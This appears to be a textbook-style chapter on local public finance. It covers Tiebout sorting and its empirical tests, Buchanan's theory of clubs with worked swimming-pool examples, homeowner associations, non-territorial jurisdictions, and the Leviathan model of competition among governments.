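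The three towns that spend 2, 5 and 11 can have this problem too. Suppose each town also has a fixed running cost of 500, so each of its 100 households pays 5. If the first two towns merged and spent 4, the running cost would fall to 2.5 per household. Adding the loss from not getting their ideal spending, the total would be 4.5 for households that want 2 and 3.5 for those that want 5, so both groups would be better off than they are now, at 5. But a single household that moved from the first town to the second would face a total of almost 8, so nobody moves, and the merger can happen only if the two towns agree on it.

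## Do people in fact sort by taxes and services?

Economists have tested whether people consider taxes and services when they choose where to live, whether each community ends up with residents who want similar things, and whether the outcome is efficient. Evidence for one of these is often treated as evidence for the others. But families may pay more to live near a good school and still disagree with their neighbours about the rest of the budget. And although the three towns that spend 2, 5 and 11 are perfectly sorted, two of them would be better off merging if each has a fixed running cost.

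### What taxes and schools do to house prices

If buyers care about local government, house prices should rise with better schools and fall with higher taxes, an effect called capitalisation. Wallace Oates's *The Effects of Property Taxes and Local Public Spending on Property Values* (1969) tested this in 53 residential New Jersey towns of 10,000 to 50,000 people, all in the New York metropolitan region. Oates compared each town's median house value with its property tax rate and school spending per pupil, allowing for distance to Manhattan, the size and age of the houses, and residents' incomes. House prices can also affect tax rates, because a town with expensive houses can raise the same money at a lower rate. He used a two-stage method designed to separate this from the effect of taxes on prices.

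Oates estimated that raising the tax rate from 2 to 3 per cent, with no improvement in services, would cut the price of a $20,000 house by about $1,500. Raising school spending from $350 to $450 per pupil would add about $1,200. He warned that these figures were only orders of magnitude.

Oates compared his estimate of $1,500 with the fall in price he would expect if buyers took full account of the tax increase, which he put at about $2,260 for a house that lasts forty years and an interest rate of 5 per cent. This is less than the present value of an extra 1 per cent of $20,000, or $200, a year for forty years, which is about $3,430, because the tax bill shrinks as the price falls. On a house worth $17,740, a 3 per cent tax is about $532 a year, or $132 more than the old bill, and an extra $132 a year has a present value of roughly $2,260. Oates's estimate is two-thirds of this.

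This is good evidence that buyers notice what local governments do. Oates's estimates also imply that owners who sell after a tax rise escape only a third of the loss, so the household that would leave its town to save 13 would put up with a loss of up to 39.

Homeowners have a strong reason to use voice rather than exit. Fischel (1998) points out that better schools raise the value of every home in the district if the extra tax is not excessive, so even homeowners without school-age children have a stake in well-run schools. He argues that court-ordered reforms weakened this incentive by shifting school funding from towns to states, and that the quality of education fell as a result.

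Capitalisation also casts doubt on the claim that sorting is efficient. Matthew Edel and Elliott Sclar objected in 1974 that if new communities could form freely, taxes and services should hardly affect house prices in the long run. If buyers will pay $1,200 extra for a house in a district with better schools, developers have a reason to build more houses in similar districts, which should eventually remove the premium. A lasting premium suggests that more people want to live in such places than can find a house there. Melo (2024), in *Decentralized Finance and Local Public Goods*, makes the same point about later research, arguing that evidence of capitalisation shows that people respond to services but also counts against the idea that everyone has found the town they want.

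### Who leaves when the air gets worse?

House prices show what buyers will pay, but not whether people move. To look for moves, Banzhaf and Walsh (2008), in *Do People Vote with Their Feet?*, covered the urban parts of California with 25,166 circles, each half a mile across, and measured how each circle's population changed between 1990 and 2000. They compared circles near factories that had reported toxic emissions to the federal government with circles that had no such factory nearby.

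Earlier researchers had mostly used census tracts and found little sign of movement. But some Californian tracts are larger than a thousand square miles, so people could move away from a factory without leaving the tract. Banzhaf and Walsh also compared circles within the same school district or postal code, where schools and job prospects should be much the same.

With these and other controls, circles that already had emissions in 1990 lost 10 to 12 per cent of their population over the decade, relative to similar clean circles. Those that became clean gained 5 to 6 per cent relative to those that stayed polluted. However, these averages give a circle with 50 residents the same weight as one with 2,000. When Banzhaf and Walsh weighted the circles by population, the relative loss in polluted circles fell to 4 or 5 per cent and the gain in newly clean ones to 3 per cent. The effect of a new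 polluter was mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

Population changes of this size may hide a larger number of departures, because when a family leaves a polluted street, another family may buy its house at a lower price. Banzhaf and Walsh's model predicts that the newcomers will tend to be poorer if the change in pollution is large. In their data, average household income rose by $2,200 to $2,600 less in polluted circles than in similar clean ones, but in most versions of the analysis this difference disappeared once they weighted the circles by population. A government that loses residents this way may lose tax revenue because house prices fall, even though few houses stand empty.

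The people who left these circles may have stayed under the same government. Someone who moves a mile from a factory may keep the same job and school and pay the same taxes, so the move is much easier than leaving town. The study supports Tiebout's assumption that people respond to local conditions, but it cannot show how many would change towns over a tax or a swimming pool.

Longer moves are easier for people with more money. In *Tiebout Sorting and Toxic Releases*, De Silva (2024) combined data on migration between American counties with pollution data and found that households moving to cleaner counties were relatively rich. If poorer households cannot afford to follow, their right to leave protects them less from pollution.

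### Why people say they move

Few Americans say they moved because of local government. Rhode and Strumpf's *Assessing the Importance of Tiebout Sorting* (2003) used a national survey of more than 50,000 homes that began in 1973. Among households that had moved in the previous year, only 5 per cent gave public services, including schools, as their main reason. About half had moved mainly for work or to be near family and friends. The answers were similar for moves within a metropolitan area, where a family can often change towns without changing jobs.

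These answers are consistent with some sorting, since a family that moves for a job can still compare suburbs before choosing one. But the survey suggests that bad services alone seldom make people leave. A government that lets its services decline may therefore lose few current residents, and the main effect may be that newcomers choose to live elsewhere.

Rhode and Strumpf report that 11 per cent of Americans in 1940 lived in a different county from five years earlier, and that the share rose to 19 per cent by 1990. They considered this more than enough movement for substantial sorting. Suppose two equally large groups start out evenly mixed across two regions. Half of the population must change regions for the groups to separate completely, which would take twelve and a half years if 4 per cent of the population made such a move each year.

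The share of Americans who changed homes within a year fell from about 20 per cent in the late 1940s to about 8 per cent in 2021, according to the Census Bureau.

### Did cheaper travel make communities more different?

Rhode and Strumpf also devised a test that covers more than a century. If the cost of moving keeps people in towns that don't suit them, people should sort more thoroughly as moving becomes cheaper, and towns should become more different from one another.

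Suppose two towns have 100 households each, and each town spends the average of what its residents want. In the first town, 60 households want to spend 2 and 40 want to spend 11, so it spends 5.6. In the second town the numbers are reversed, and it spends 7.4. A household in the first town that wants 11 would gain 1.8 by moving to the second, so it stays if moving costs 2 but moves if the cost falls to 1.5. Its move lowers the average in the first town and raises it in the second. The wider gap gives the other households that would prefer the other town more reason to move, and they keep moving until the first town spends 2 and the second spends 11.

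Moving became much cheaper. After allowing for inflation, a mile of rail travel cost about a third as much in 1995 as in 1895, and the cost of shipping household goods fell by more than 60 per cent between 1936 and 1995. A three-minute telephone call across the United States cost almost $314 in 1915, in 1998 dollars, and less than a dollar by 1995, so migrants could keep in touch with the people they left behind.

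Yet American communities mostly became more alike. Rhode and Strumpf measured differences in taxes and spending by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The coefficient for school taxes in a national sample of municipalities fell by two-thirds between 1880 and 1992. The coefficient for education spending per head across all counties outside Alaska fell from 0.66 in 1890 to 0.25 in 1992.

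They could not observe what residents wanted, so they used characteristics that correlate with political preferences, such as race, age and party. They measured sorting with a dissimilarity index, which is 0 if every community has the same mix of people and 1 if the groups live entirely apart. Across counties, the index for presidential votes fell from 0.27 in 1892 to 0.17 in 1988. Across municipalities, the index for the black share of the population fell from 0.72 in 1870 to 0.57 in 1990.

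Boston should be a favourable case for Tiebout, since its metropolitan area had 92 municipalities that ran their own schools and police. Over the twentieth century, differences in their total spending per head fell by a quarter. Racial separation between the city and its suburbs increased, but Rhode and Strumpf attribute this mainly to discrimination. The mix of incomes within each municipality hardly changed between 1949 and 1989. Nationally, more than four-fifths of the inequality in family incomes in 1989 lay within municipalities rather than between them.

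Almost every measure of the differences between places fell fastest in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when travel and communication costs also seem to have fallen fastest. State funding and court orders could have narrowed the gaps in school spending regardless of what residents wanted, but the court-ordered reforms began only in the 1970s. The data on race, age and party are weaker evidence, because two people of the same age who vote for the same party can want very different schools. Rhode and Strumpf conclude that people do care about taxes and services, but that other forces have overwhelmed this sorting over the long run.

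Gramlich and Rubinfeld (1982), in *Micro Estimates of Public Spending Demand Functions*, avoided the problem of indirect measures by asking a random sample of Michigan households how much public spending they wanted. They found that these demands varied fairly little within communities in metropolitan areas with a wide variety of services. Actual spending in urban areas was also close to what residents wanted. Gramlich and Rubinfeld took these results as a sign that Tiebout's mechanism works.

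Both results can be true, because Rhode and Strumpf studied a national trend, while Gramlich and Rubinfeld studied one state at one time. Gramlich and Rubinfeld also found the clearest agreement where people had many different towns to choose from. Neighbours with very different incomes can also want similar budgets. But agreement in a survey does not show that people moved to be with others who shared their views, since they may have come to like the services they already had.

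In *Tiebout Sorting and Neighborhood Stratification*, Bayer and McMillan (2012) simulated a fall in commuting costs. As Tiebout would expect, neighbourhoods in their model became markedly more separated by race and education, and somewhat more by income, because households could more easily live near people like themselves. Rhode and Strumpf found the opposite pattern between municipalities in 65 large metropolitan areas in 1980 and 1990, where higher commuting costs went with larger differences.

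Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between a neighbourhood and a municipality. Rhode and Strumpf found that nearly half of the racial separation between American neighbourhoods in 1980 lay within municipalities. Neighbourhoods in the same municipality share a government and receive roughly the same services, so taxes and services can hardly explain why people of different races live in different ones. Nor does sorting within a municipality give residents a government that suits them better.

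### Is the outcome efficient?

None of these tests measures efficiency directly. Doing so requires a model to estimate how well off people would be under arrangements that do not exist.

Stephen Calabrese, Dennis Epple and Richard Romano built a model in *Inefficiencies from Metropolitan Political and Fiscal Decentralization* (2012), in which households with different incomes can move freely among the towns of a metropolitan area. They chose its parameters to resemble real conditions and compared several ways of paying for local services. If each town charges every household the same fixed tax, decentralisation can be fully efficient. But if towns rely on property tax, most or all of the potential gain disappears, and a single government for the whole area often does better. This happens because poorer households follow richer ones into their towns, which is the problem Hamilton wanted to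 solve with zoning.

Zodrow and Mieszkowski found that reliance on property tax can also leave towns with too few services. In *Fiscal Decentralization with Distortionary Taxation*, Brueckner (2004) simulated both this harm and the gains from letting people choose among towns, and found that either could be larger, depending on his assumptions.

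## Can people supply shared goods by forming clubs?

Families in Tiebout's model choose among towns whose services and best sizes are already set. In *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), Buchanan asked what people would choose if they could found their own group, decide what it provides and limit who joins. At the time, economic theory dealt mostly with purely private goods, such as bread, and purely public ones, such as national defence. But Buchanan wrote that "few, if any, goods satisfy the conditions of extreme collectiveness" (quoted in Essential Scholars' *Clubs and Externalities*, 2023). A swimming pool, for example, can serve dozens of people, but beyond some number each extra swimmer makes it worse for the rest.

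Marciano (2021), in *Retrospectives*, argues that Buchanan devised his theory of clubs as an answer to Samuelson. Samuelson used a social welfare function, a formula that weighs one person's gains against another's, to divide the cost of a public good. Buchanan thought that no outsider could know people's preferences, so he wanted each person to pay exactly what they were willing to pay. The same reasoning led him to the unanimity rule, which clubs satisfy because nobody has to join.

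A club can also control its numbers by turning newcomers away or charging them for the crowding they cause, though it has less control over people who leave. Buchanan distrusted the free movement in Tiebout's theory, and *The Distance between Buchanan's 'An Economic Theory of Clubs' and Tiebout's* concludes that he cannot have meant his clubs as a complement to that theory.

### How many members, and how large a pool?

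In Buchanan's simplest model, the members are all alike and split the cost equally. Let X be the size of the pool, N the number of members, B(X, N) the yearly value of the pool to each member, and C(X) its yearly cost. Each member gains

B(X, N) − C(X)/N.

The members choose both X and N to make this as large as possible. They admit people until the saving from sharing the cost with one more member equals the added crowding:

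C(X)/N² = −∂B/∂N.

They enlarge the pool until the benefits of a further enlargement, summed over all the members, equal its cost:

N × ∂B/∂X = C′(X).

We add up the members' benefits because they all share the same swimming pool. If an extra lane costs $3,000 a year and is worth $70 a year to each of 50 members, they should build it because the total benefit is $3,500, although no single member would pay for it alone.

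Suppose a pool costs $10,000 a year and each member adds $4 of crowding for everyone, themselves included. Each member then bears

10,000/N + 4N.

The fiftieth member lowers each other member's fee by $4.08 and adds $4 to each one's crowding costs, so the others gain by admitting that person. A fifty-first would lower each fee by only $3.92, less than the added crowding cost. The best size is therefore 50, at which each member bears $400, half in fees and half in crowding costs. For any fixed cost F and crowding cost c, the best size is the square root of F/c.

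The club has to choose its pool and its membership together. Suppose a larger pool would cost $16,200 a year but cut the crowding cost from $4 to $2. With 50 members, each would bear $424, so the club would reject it. With 90 members, each would bear only $360. A club that fixed its membership at 50 before choosing a pool would miss this lower cost.

### Why 120 swimmers cannot settle

Now suppose that 120 people want to swim and only the smaller pool is available. The cheapest division is two clubs of 60, in which each member bears a cost of about $407, compared with $410 in three clubs of 40. But any 50 of them could form a new club and bear $400 each. If the other 70 then shared one pool, they would bear about $423 each, so 50 of them would also gain by leaving. The last 20 would bear $580 each. They could attract 30 people from the other clubs by setting fees so that the 30 bore $390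 each and the 20 bore $415 each. That would leave the other clubs short of members, and the regrouping would start again.

Side payments cannot stop this. Any 50 people can have a pool for a total of $20,000, so no group of 50 will pay more than that for long. If that is true of every group of 50, the average payment cannot exceed $400 per person, and all 120 people together will pay at most $48,000. But even the cheapest way of dividing them into clubs costs $48,800. The core, which is economists' term for the set of arrangements that no group can improve on by leaving, is therefore empty.

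A unanimity rule covering all 120 people would keep the two clubs of 60 intact, because those who stood to lose could veto a breakaway. When people are free to form clubs, a breakaway needs agreement only among those leaving. In the first breakaway, the 50 who leave gain about $333 in total, while the other 70 lose about $1,133. So a series of voluntary agreements can leave people worse off as a whole.

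A leaving fee of $7 would hold both clubs together, because nobody in a club of 60 can save that much by leaving. A low exit cost like this can protect members from each other's departures, although high exit costs let a majority exploit the people who are stuck.

Large populations ease the problem because the people left over can spread across many clubs. With 1,020 people in twenty clubs of 51, each person would bear a cost of $400.08, and any 50 who broke away would save only 8 cents each. In mathematical models with an unlimited number of people and clubs of limited size, stable arrangements exist even when members care who else belongs. But even a large population may include few people who want a particular good. For example, a city of a million may have only 120 people who want to play water polo.

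### What it costs to keep people out

If non-members could swim without paying, everyone would have a reason to let others found the club, just as Bob and Sally each waited for the other to pay for the radio station. A gate removes that reason, because people who pretend not to want the pool can't use it. Charging the same price for each visit reveals more about how much people want the pool, since keen swimmers come more often and pay more in total.

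Buchanan assumed that keeping people out costs nothing. Suppose a gate and an attendant cost $2,100 a year. The best size rises to 55 members, and each bears $440 a year. If the pool is worth $420 a year to each person, no club will form. Yet 50 people who could trust each other to pay would each gain $20 a year without a gate.

A yearly pass costs less to administer than a charge for each visit, but pass holders will keep coming until another swim is worth nothing to them, however crowded the pool is. Charging for each visit makes them take crowding into account. Technology has narrowed the cost difference for some goods, such as toll roads, which can now charge passing cars without booths.

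Exclusion is wasteful when a good does not get crowded. One more viewer of a subscription television channel leaves nobody worse off. If the channel costs $8 and someone would pay only $5, that person goes without and nobody else gains. Clubs therefore work best for goods that get crowded and that non-members can be kept from using, which leaves out street lighting and much else that towns provide.

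### Homeowner associations

When it is hard to exclude people who don't pay for a shared good, developers can make membership a condition of owning a home. In many American housing developments, every buyer must join a homeowner association and pay fees for shared services such as private roads, gardens and lighting. The association doesn't need to keep its light from reaching particular homes, because every household under its lights already has to pay.

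The Foundation for Community Association Research's *2025 Fact Book Dashboard Guidance* (2026) puts the number of community associations, including condominiums and housing cooperatives, at 373,000 at the end of 2025. They had more than 78 million residents and collected over $124 billion in fees, or about $1,600 per resident. In 1970, 10,000 associations had 2.1 million residents, according to the foundation's *2025 U.S. National and State Statistical Review* (2026).

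A homeowners' association comes closer than a town to the unanimous agreement on a constitution that Buchanan and Tullock imagined, because every owner accepts its rules when buying a home. The main complaint is that buyers consent only once, and later majorities bind them. An elected board can usually raise the fees, and a large enough majority of owners can usually change the rules.

Suppose a couple buys a flat, planning to let it while they work abroad, and two-thirds of the owners later vote to ban letting. In one sense the couple accepted this risk when they agreed to a rule that allowed such votes. But they can escape the ban only by selling the flat, and the buyer will not be able to let it either. Someone who quits a swimming club over a new rule loses at most the rest of a year's fee. Requiring every owner's consent to new rules would protect the couple, but in a block of 200 flats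 it would also let any one owner block a change that the other 199 wanted. People who form a club therefore still have to choose between external costs and decision costs, and the choice matters most when leaving means selling a home.

The original consent also means less if buyers have few alternatives. The foundation's *2026 HOA Outlook* (2025) reports that associations account for roughly a third of American housing, and that local governments increasingly rely on them to support infrastructure and services. Someone looking for a new house in a growing suburb may find only houses that come with an association.

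In the foundation's own 2026 survey, more than eight in ten residents rated their experience positively or neutrally (*Survey Finds More Than 8 in 10 Americans Living in Community Associations*). This is some evidence that associations don't routinely mistreat their members. But the figure combines indifferent residents with satisfied ones, and a survey of current residents leaves out anyone unhappy enough to have sold.

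### Leaving a government without leaving home

A homeowner association ties membership to a piece of land, so an owner cannot give up one and keep the other. Governments usually do the same. Vanberg (2024), in *Competitive federalism, individual autonomy, and citizen sovereignty*, argues that the theory of competitive federalism has wrongly taken this tie for granted. By considering only exit from a territory, the theory obscures the possibility of giving up membership while staying in the territory.

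In an earlier version of the paper, Vanberg (2022) distinguishes between a government's work as a "territorial enterprise" and as a "club-enterprise". An Italian who works in Zurich, for instance, uses Swiss roads and relies on the Swiss police without being a Swiss citizen, and remains a member of the Italian state while living outside its territory.

This affects which taxes people can escape by moving. If a tax pays for local roads, someone who moves away stops using them and has no reason to keep paying. If it pays for something that members owe each other, such as support for the poor, a government could keep charging members who live elsewhere until they gave up their membership. The United States already taxes its citizens wherever they live. Vanberg sketches a principle of taxation based on this distinction and argues that competition between governments could not undermine it, but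 he concedes that practical ways to collect such taxes would be very hard to find.

The Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger proposed that people be able to change some of their governments without moving, through units they called functional, overlapping, competing jurisdictions. Each would perform one or a few tasks, such as schooling or refuse collection, over whatever area suited the task, and could tax its members. In *A New Concept of European Federalism*, Frey (2009) explains that a whole commune (the smallest political unit) could join a jurisdiction, and a resident could then leave only by moving. Other jurisdictions would admit individuals, so next-door neighbours might pay school taxes to different ones. The law could still require everyone to belong to some school jurisdiction, just as many countries require health insurance but let people choose the insurer.

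Frey wants to make leaving as easy as possible, but would let existing members decide what newcomers must pay to join. He doesn't think exit is enough to make governments efficient, so members would also elect the managers and could call referendums. He answers the objection that people would have too many votes to cast by arguing that all the jurisdictions could vote on the same three or four dates a year, and that a single question about schools is easier to judge than a general government's whole record.

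Redistribution is a harder problem. Frey points out that rich and poor would have less reason to live apart if they could choose their services without moving. But where people would pay for redistribution only if forced to, he would leave it to higher levels of government or to special jurisdictions at national or European level. He also accepts some central regulation of school jurisdictions, since people without children might otherwise choose one with no schools and no taxes. So Frey's system still needs some taxes that people cannot escape by switching jurisdictions.

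Switzerland already has units that partly fit the proposal. Frey counted 2,940 general-purpose communes there and roughly 5,000 more with special functions. School communes levy their own taxes, at rates set by a citizens' meeting, but each serves one or more whole communes, so a family that dislikes its school commune would normally have to move. The Protestant and Catholic churches have communes that people are free to join, though members must pay the church's tax. Religion is the clearest case, which makes sense because a household can change churches without affecting its neighbours' worship but could hardly change sewers on its own.

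Frey blames the scarcity of such jurisdictions on laws that forbid them and on politicians who would lose power to them. In the United States, special districts provide particular services, and he cites 1984 research that found the independent, democratic ones significantly more efficient. He writes that existing municipalities try to prevent new ones and that several states require a minimum population. Such obstacles may explain why more places don't have separate school governments, but even without them, it might still be hard for two households on one street to have different police forces.

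The economist Trent MacDonald goes further in *The Political Economy of Non-Territorial Exit* (2019), which explores splitting up the functions of government and letting people choose a provider for each without moving. One chapter, *Spontaneous order in the formation of non-territorial political jurisdictions*, notes that borders can stay fixed when people can move between states, and considers whether people could stay put if states could move instead. A family that could change governments without moving would not have to weigh public services against jobs, and the chapter argues that jobs often matter more.

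Households could gain a lot from being able to switch governments without moving. The household in the earlier example would put up with a loss of $13,000 before leaving its town. If it could switch without moving, and another government offered services just as good, it would lose at most the cost of switching, which might be only a few hundred dollars.

MacDonald and Potts (2016) model this kind of competition in *Cryptosecession and the limits of taxation*. In their model, as people become better able to move to non-territorial jurisdictions, governments can exploit them less through taxes, and eventually not at all. MacDonald and Potts think the most likely route is "cryptosecession", in which people use encryption to hide their economic activity from the government. The result then depends on how much people can hide and how much the government can still see. MacDonald's doctoral thesis,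 *Theory of Unbundled and Non-Territorial Governance*, acknowledges that such a system has not yet arisen in its pure form, but finds that some cryptographic "virtual states" come close.

Cryptosecession would protect some people much better than others. A programmer who earns digital currency from foreign clients might be able to hide that income, but a nurse on a hospital payroll cannot hide a salary, and nobody can hide a house. If the government still needs the revenue, it may raise taxes on the income and property it can still observe. Unless it can withhold its services from people who hide their income, they can keep using roads and police that taxpayers like the nurse pay for.

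## Does competition among governments stop them exploiting residents?

Feld (2014), in *James Buchanan's theory of federalism*, divides Buchanan's work on federalism into three stages. From the 1950s to the early 1970s, Buchanan asked how a federation could treat people fairly and use its resources well. From the mid-1970s he modelled governments as exploiters that take as much revenue as they can, and he valued competition as a way to restrain them. Later he combined these views and added that small governments give people more control over politics and more interest in it.

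*Federalism and Fiscal Equity* (1950) belongs to the first stage. Suppose every state spends $3,000 per resident and taxes all income at a single rate. A state with an average income of $60,000 needs a rate of 5 per cent, and one with an average of $30,000 needs 10 per cent. Someone who earns $60,000 then pays $3,000 in the rich state and $6,000 in the poor one for the same services. Buchanan wanted the central government to make payments to even out these differences. In 1970 he and Wagner defended such payments on grounds of efficiency, but by 1980 he was describing revenue sharing as a cartel, an agreement among competitors to keep their prices up.

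### A government that wants only revenue

Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan, in *The Power to Tax* (1980), call a government that cares only about revenue Leviathan. It collects revenue R, spends G on public goods and keeps the surplus S for its own purposes:

S = R − G.

If it must spend a fixed share a of its revenue on public goods, then G = aR and

S = (1 − a)R.

With a = 0.7, a government that collects $10,000 per household provides $7,000 of services and keeps $3,000.

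The surplus disappears if the government either spends all its revenue on services (a = 1) or collects none (R = 0). Chapter 9 of *The Power to Tax* includes a case of each.

In the limiting case, moving costs nothing, nobody prefers one place to another for its own sake, and each government's services benefit only its own residents. If one town taxes each household $10,000 and provides $7,000 of services, another can offer the same services for $9,000, and everyone will move there. A third can then charge $8,000. The bidding continues until a reaches 1, however greedy the officials are.

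Revenue falls to zero if states must provide a service that benefits the whole country and cannot be withheld from anyone, such as weather forecasts. A state that taxed its residents for the service would lose them all to states where they could use the forecasts for free, so no state collects the tax and nobody gets a forecast. Brennan and Buchanan argue that people may still be better off than under a central government. If the service is worth $500 to each household and costs $300 per household, each loses $200 by going without it. A central government that provided the service and kept a surplus of $250 per household would leave each household $50 worse off than having no forecasts.

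States can safely provide a service for the whole country if they can keep outsiders from using it. The entire population would then live in one state to share the cost as widely as possible. That state still could not take a surplus, because any of the empty states could offer everyone better terms.

Locational rents let the government take a surplus again. Suppose living near a beach is worth an extra $2,000 a year to each household in a coastal town. The town's government can collect $10,000 a year from each household, provide $8,000 of services and lose nobody to an inland town that spends all its revenue on services. Brennan and Buchanan point out that residents of the most attractive places are the most exposed to exploitation, while those of a dull town with "neither sunny beaches nor oil beneath the rocks" may be quite safe. If house prices reflect the value of the beach, the surplus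 comes from landowners, who cannot take their land elsewhere.

Governments can also take more from residents who would have to move farther to escape them. Someone in Florida may hardly care whether they live in Broward County or neighbouring Dade County, but care a lot about staying in Florida. The state government can therefore take more from them than either county can. Brennan and Buchanan conclude that people should tightly limit central governments' power to tax but can leave local governments with broader powers. In practice, however, central governments have the taxes with the greatest potential revenue.

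Having many governments close together also makes it harder for them to collude. Each would like the others to charge high taxes, but can gain residents by undercutting them. Brennan and Buchanan suggest that revenue sharing lets states collude anyway, because the central government collects a uniform tax and shares out the proceeds, with smaller grants for any state that undercuts the rest. They therefore oppose revenue sharing, even though it can serve the fairness Buchanan wanted in 1950.

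### A strong centre with little to do

Competition between states works only if people, goods and capital can cross their borders. Brennan and Buchanan note that no country's constitution can guarantee that its neighbours will stay open, but a federation can guarantee openness among its own members. In his later essay on federalism, Buchanan made this the central government's main task. It would have to be strong enough to keep the whole economy open and protect property and contracts, but the constitution would forbid it to do much else. The competing states would handle any other collective activities.

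Buchanan placed this ideal in the middle of a spectrum, with fully independent states at one end and a single all-powerful government at the other. Moving towards the middle from either end gives individuals more protection. In 1787 the American states had too much independence, so James Madison was right to want a stronger central government. By the 1990s Buchanan thought that the United States had become far too centralised, partly because the Civil War had ended secession as a check on the central government. He considered Mexico too centralised as well. The countries of Europe were still too independent of one another, so he supported a stronger central authority there, provided that it kept to its few tasks. He accused British opponents of the idea of caring more about national sovereignty than about individual liberty.

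In virtual exit, residents demand that their government do what they see a neighbouring one doing. This doesn't require free movement or low moving costs, but it does require governments that differ. Buchanan asked how much safer the communist regimes would have been if all of Europe had been communist. *Decentralized Taxation and the Size of Government* (Feld, Kirchgässner and Schaltegger, 2003) describes a related benefit called laboratory federalism. One state can try a new policy without doing much harm elsewhere if it fails, and other governments can copy it if it works.

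Jean-Luc Migué, in a reply to Buchanan, warned that a federation whose central government expands beyond its narrow role may be worse than a single government. In Canada, both the federal government and the provinces were active in housing, culture, job training and social services. If either level held back, the other could launch the programme and win the votes. Migué compared them to two companies pumping oil from the same field, each hurrying because the other will take whatever it leaves. People can escape a province's excesses by moving to another province, but federal programmes still apply to them there.

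### What can competition destroy?

Critics of tax competition assume that governments want to serve their residents. In 1986 Zodrow and Mieszkowski, and separately John Wilson, showed that such governments may provide too few public services if they have to tax mobile capital.

Suppose ten states each have $1 billion of business capital and tax it at 2 per cent, raising $20 million each. One state considers a rate of 3 per cent to improve its schools. If $200 million of capital leaves for the other states, it will collect $24 million, a gain of $4 million. The other states will together collect $4 million more on the capital that arrives. Businesses that stay will pay $8 million more, which we assume they pass on to residents through lower wages and higher prices. If each extra dollar spent on schools is worth $1.50 to residents, they would bear $8 million for a benefit of $6 million, so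 the state leaves the rate at 2 per cent.

If all ten states raised the rate together, the capital would have no reason to move between them. Each state would collect an extra $10 million, and its residents would get schools worth $15 million more. *Federalism and Public Choice* (Hills 2009) calls the windfall to other states a fiscal externality because the state that sets the tax ignores it.

Brennan and Buchanan's earlier model contains an answer to these critics. Suppose the ten governments would spend only 60 per cent of the extra money on schools and keep the rest. Residents of each state would then pay $10 million for $6 million of school spending, worth $9 million to them, so they would be better off if competition kept the tax down. Since each dollar spent on schools is worth $1.50 to residents, they gain from the joint increase only if governments spend more than two-thirds of the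 extra money on schools. Brennan and Buchanan therefore thought that local governments "starved" of funds might be a sign that competition was working well.

Competition can also change what governments buy. In a model by Michael Keen and Maurice Marchand, firms can move but workers cannot, so governments spend too much on things that attract firms and too little on services for residents. *New Evidence on Fiscal Decentralization and the Size of Government* (Fiva 2005) quotes them describing the result as "too many business centers and airports but not enough parks or libraries". Brennan and Buchanan's answer does not deal with this, because a government can spend every dollar on public services and still choose the wrong mix.

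Competition may also limit redistribution that residents want. Suppose 1,000 taxpayers in a county are happy to pay $300 each so that 100 poor neighbours can receive $3,000 each. If 50 more poor people move in, the county must either cut the payment to $2,000 or raise the tax to $450. At $450 some taxpayers may leave, which raises the bill for the others. Every county faces the same risk, so all of them may offer less than their residents would like. George Stigler concluded in 1957 that redistribution had to be a national task.

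*The Power to Tax* sets aside redistribution between regions in its discussion of grants. Buchanan's later essay offers a reply based on what he called moral capacity. He thought people naturally care about those near them, and said he cared more about the people of Montgomery County, Virginia, than about those of Kern County, California. In his view, moving welfare payments to the central government turned them into a contest between groups that each wanted more for themselves, and this was a major cause of the welfare state's breakdown. Local concern may explain why the 1,000 taxpayers are willing to pay, but it does not stop the 50 newcomers from arriving. A county could make newcomers wait several years before they qualify, though this would make it harder for poor people to leave a place that treats them badly.

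In 1997 the economist Hans-Werner Sinn made a more general objection. Governments took on many of their tasks because markets had failed at them, so a market among governments is likely to fail at the same tasks. This can happen when a service has large fixed costs. Suppose a port costs $90 million a year to keep open, plus $1 million for each shipping company that uses it. With 30 companies, the government must charge each one $4 million to cover its costs. If a neighbouring country has a similar port with room to spare, it gains by accepting a company at any price above $1 million. Competition can push both prices down towards $1 million, and then each government must close its port or raise nearly $90 million from people who cannot leave. Sinn made a similar argument about social insurance, because people who already know they will be rich have a reason to escape it.

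Buchanan's side would reply that governments also do many things because officials or powerful groups want them to. Feld and colleagues note that Sinn's criticism assumes a government that does what it should. If it does not, competition may remove a wasteful programme as well as a useful port. Hills adds that the fair comparison for competing governments is a single national government, which has its own faults, rather than a perfect market. But he finds that much of the economic writing on federalism has no theory of how a single national government behaves. Buchanan's school offers one, but in Hills's view it lacks a convincing account of politics inside the competing states, so it cannot rule out that people who leave one greedy government will end up under another.

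### Are decentralised governments smaller?

Brennan and Buchanan predicted that the more a country decentralises taxing and spending, the smaller its governments will be in total. In 1985 Oates tested this on the 48 contiguous American states and 43 countries. He found no significant effect in either group, whether he measured decentralisation by local governments' share of the money or, for the states, by the number of local governments.

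Later researchers questioned Oates's measures. Michael Nelson pointed out that nearly a third of the local governments Oates counted were special districts, many of which provided a single service such as cemeteries and some of which could not levy taxes. When Nelson counted general-purpose governments separately, he found that states with more of them had smaller state and local budgets. Marlow (1988), in *Fiscal decentralization and government size*, objected that comparisons of state and local budgets leave out federal spending, which might be lower where local governments do more. He looked at American government as a whole from 1946 to 1985, and his results supported the prediction. Feld and colleagues listed 26 studies up to 2003 and judged that about two-thirds supported it.

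But a smaller government does not necessarily exploit people less. Brülhart and Jametti (2019), in *Does tax competition tame the Leviathan?*, explain that both sides of the argument predict lower taxes. Competition reduces the surplus that greedy governments take, but it also leads benevolent governments to spend less on services such as schools. Studies that measure only the size of government cannot distinguish between these effects.

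Brülhart and Jametti tested whether competition restrains governments by comparing Swiss municipalities. A municipality taxes the same income as its canton, the regional government above it. If its tax drives income away, the canton loses revenue too, but a small municipality has little reason to care. Small municipalities may therefore set higher taxes than large ones even if they want to serve their residents. Brülhart and Jametti found this pattern where citizens vote directly on taxes, which they took as a sign of relatively benevolent government. The pattern disappeared where elected officials had more freedom. The researchers concluded that competition had restrained these officials, since small municipalities face the most competition. The evidence would be clearer if small municipalities with freer officials had set lower taxes than large ones, but it still supports Buchanan more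 directly than the studies of size do.

Ding, Liu and Qiao found something similar across 76 countries between 1972 and 2013. More decentralised countries had smaller governments, though the difference was smaller in more democratic countries. One explanation is that exit matters less where people can restrain their government by voting.

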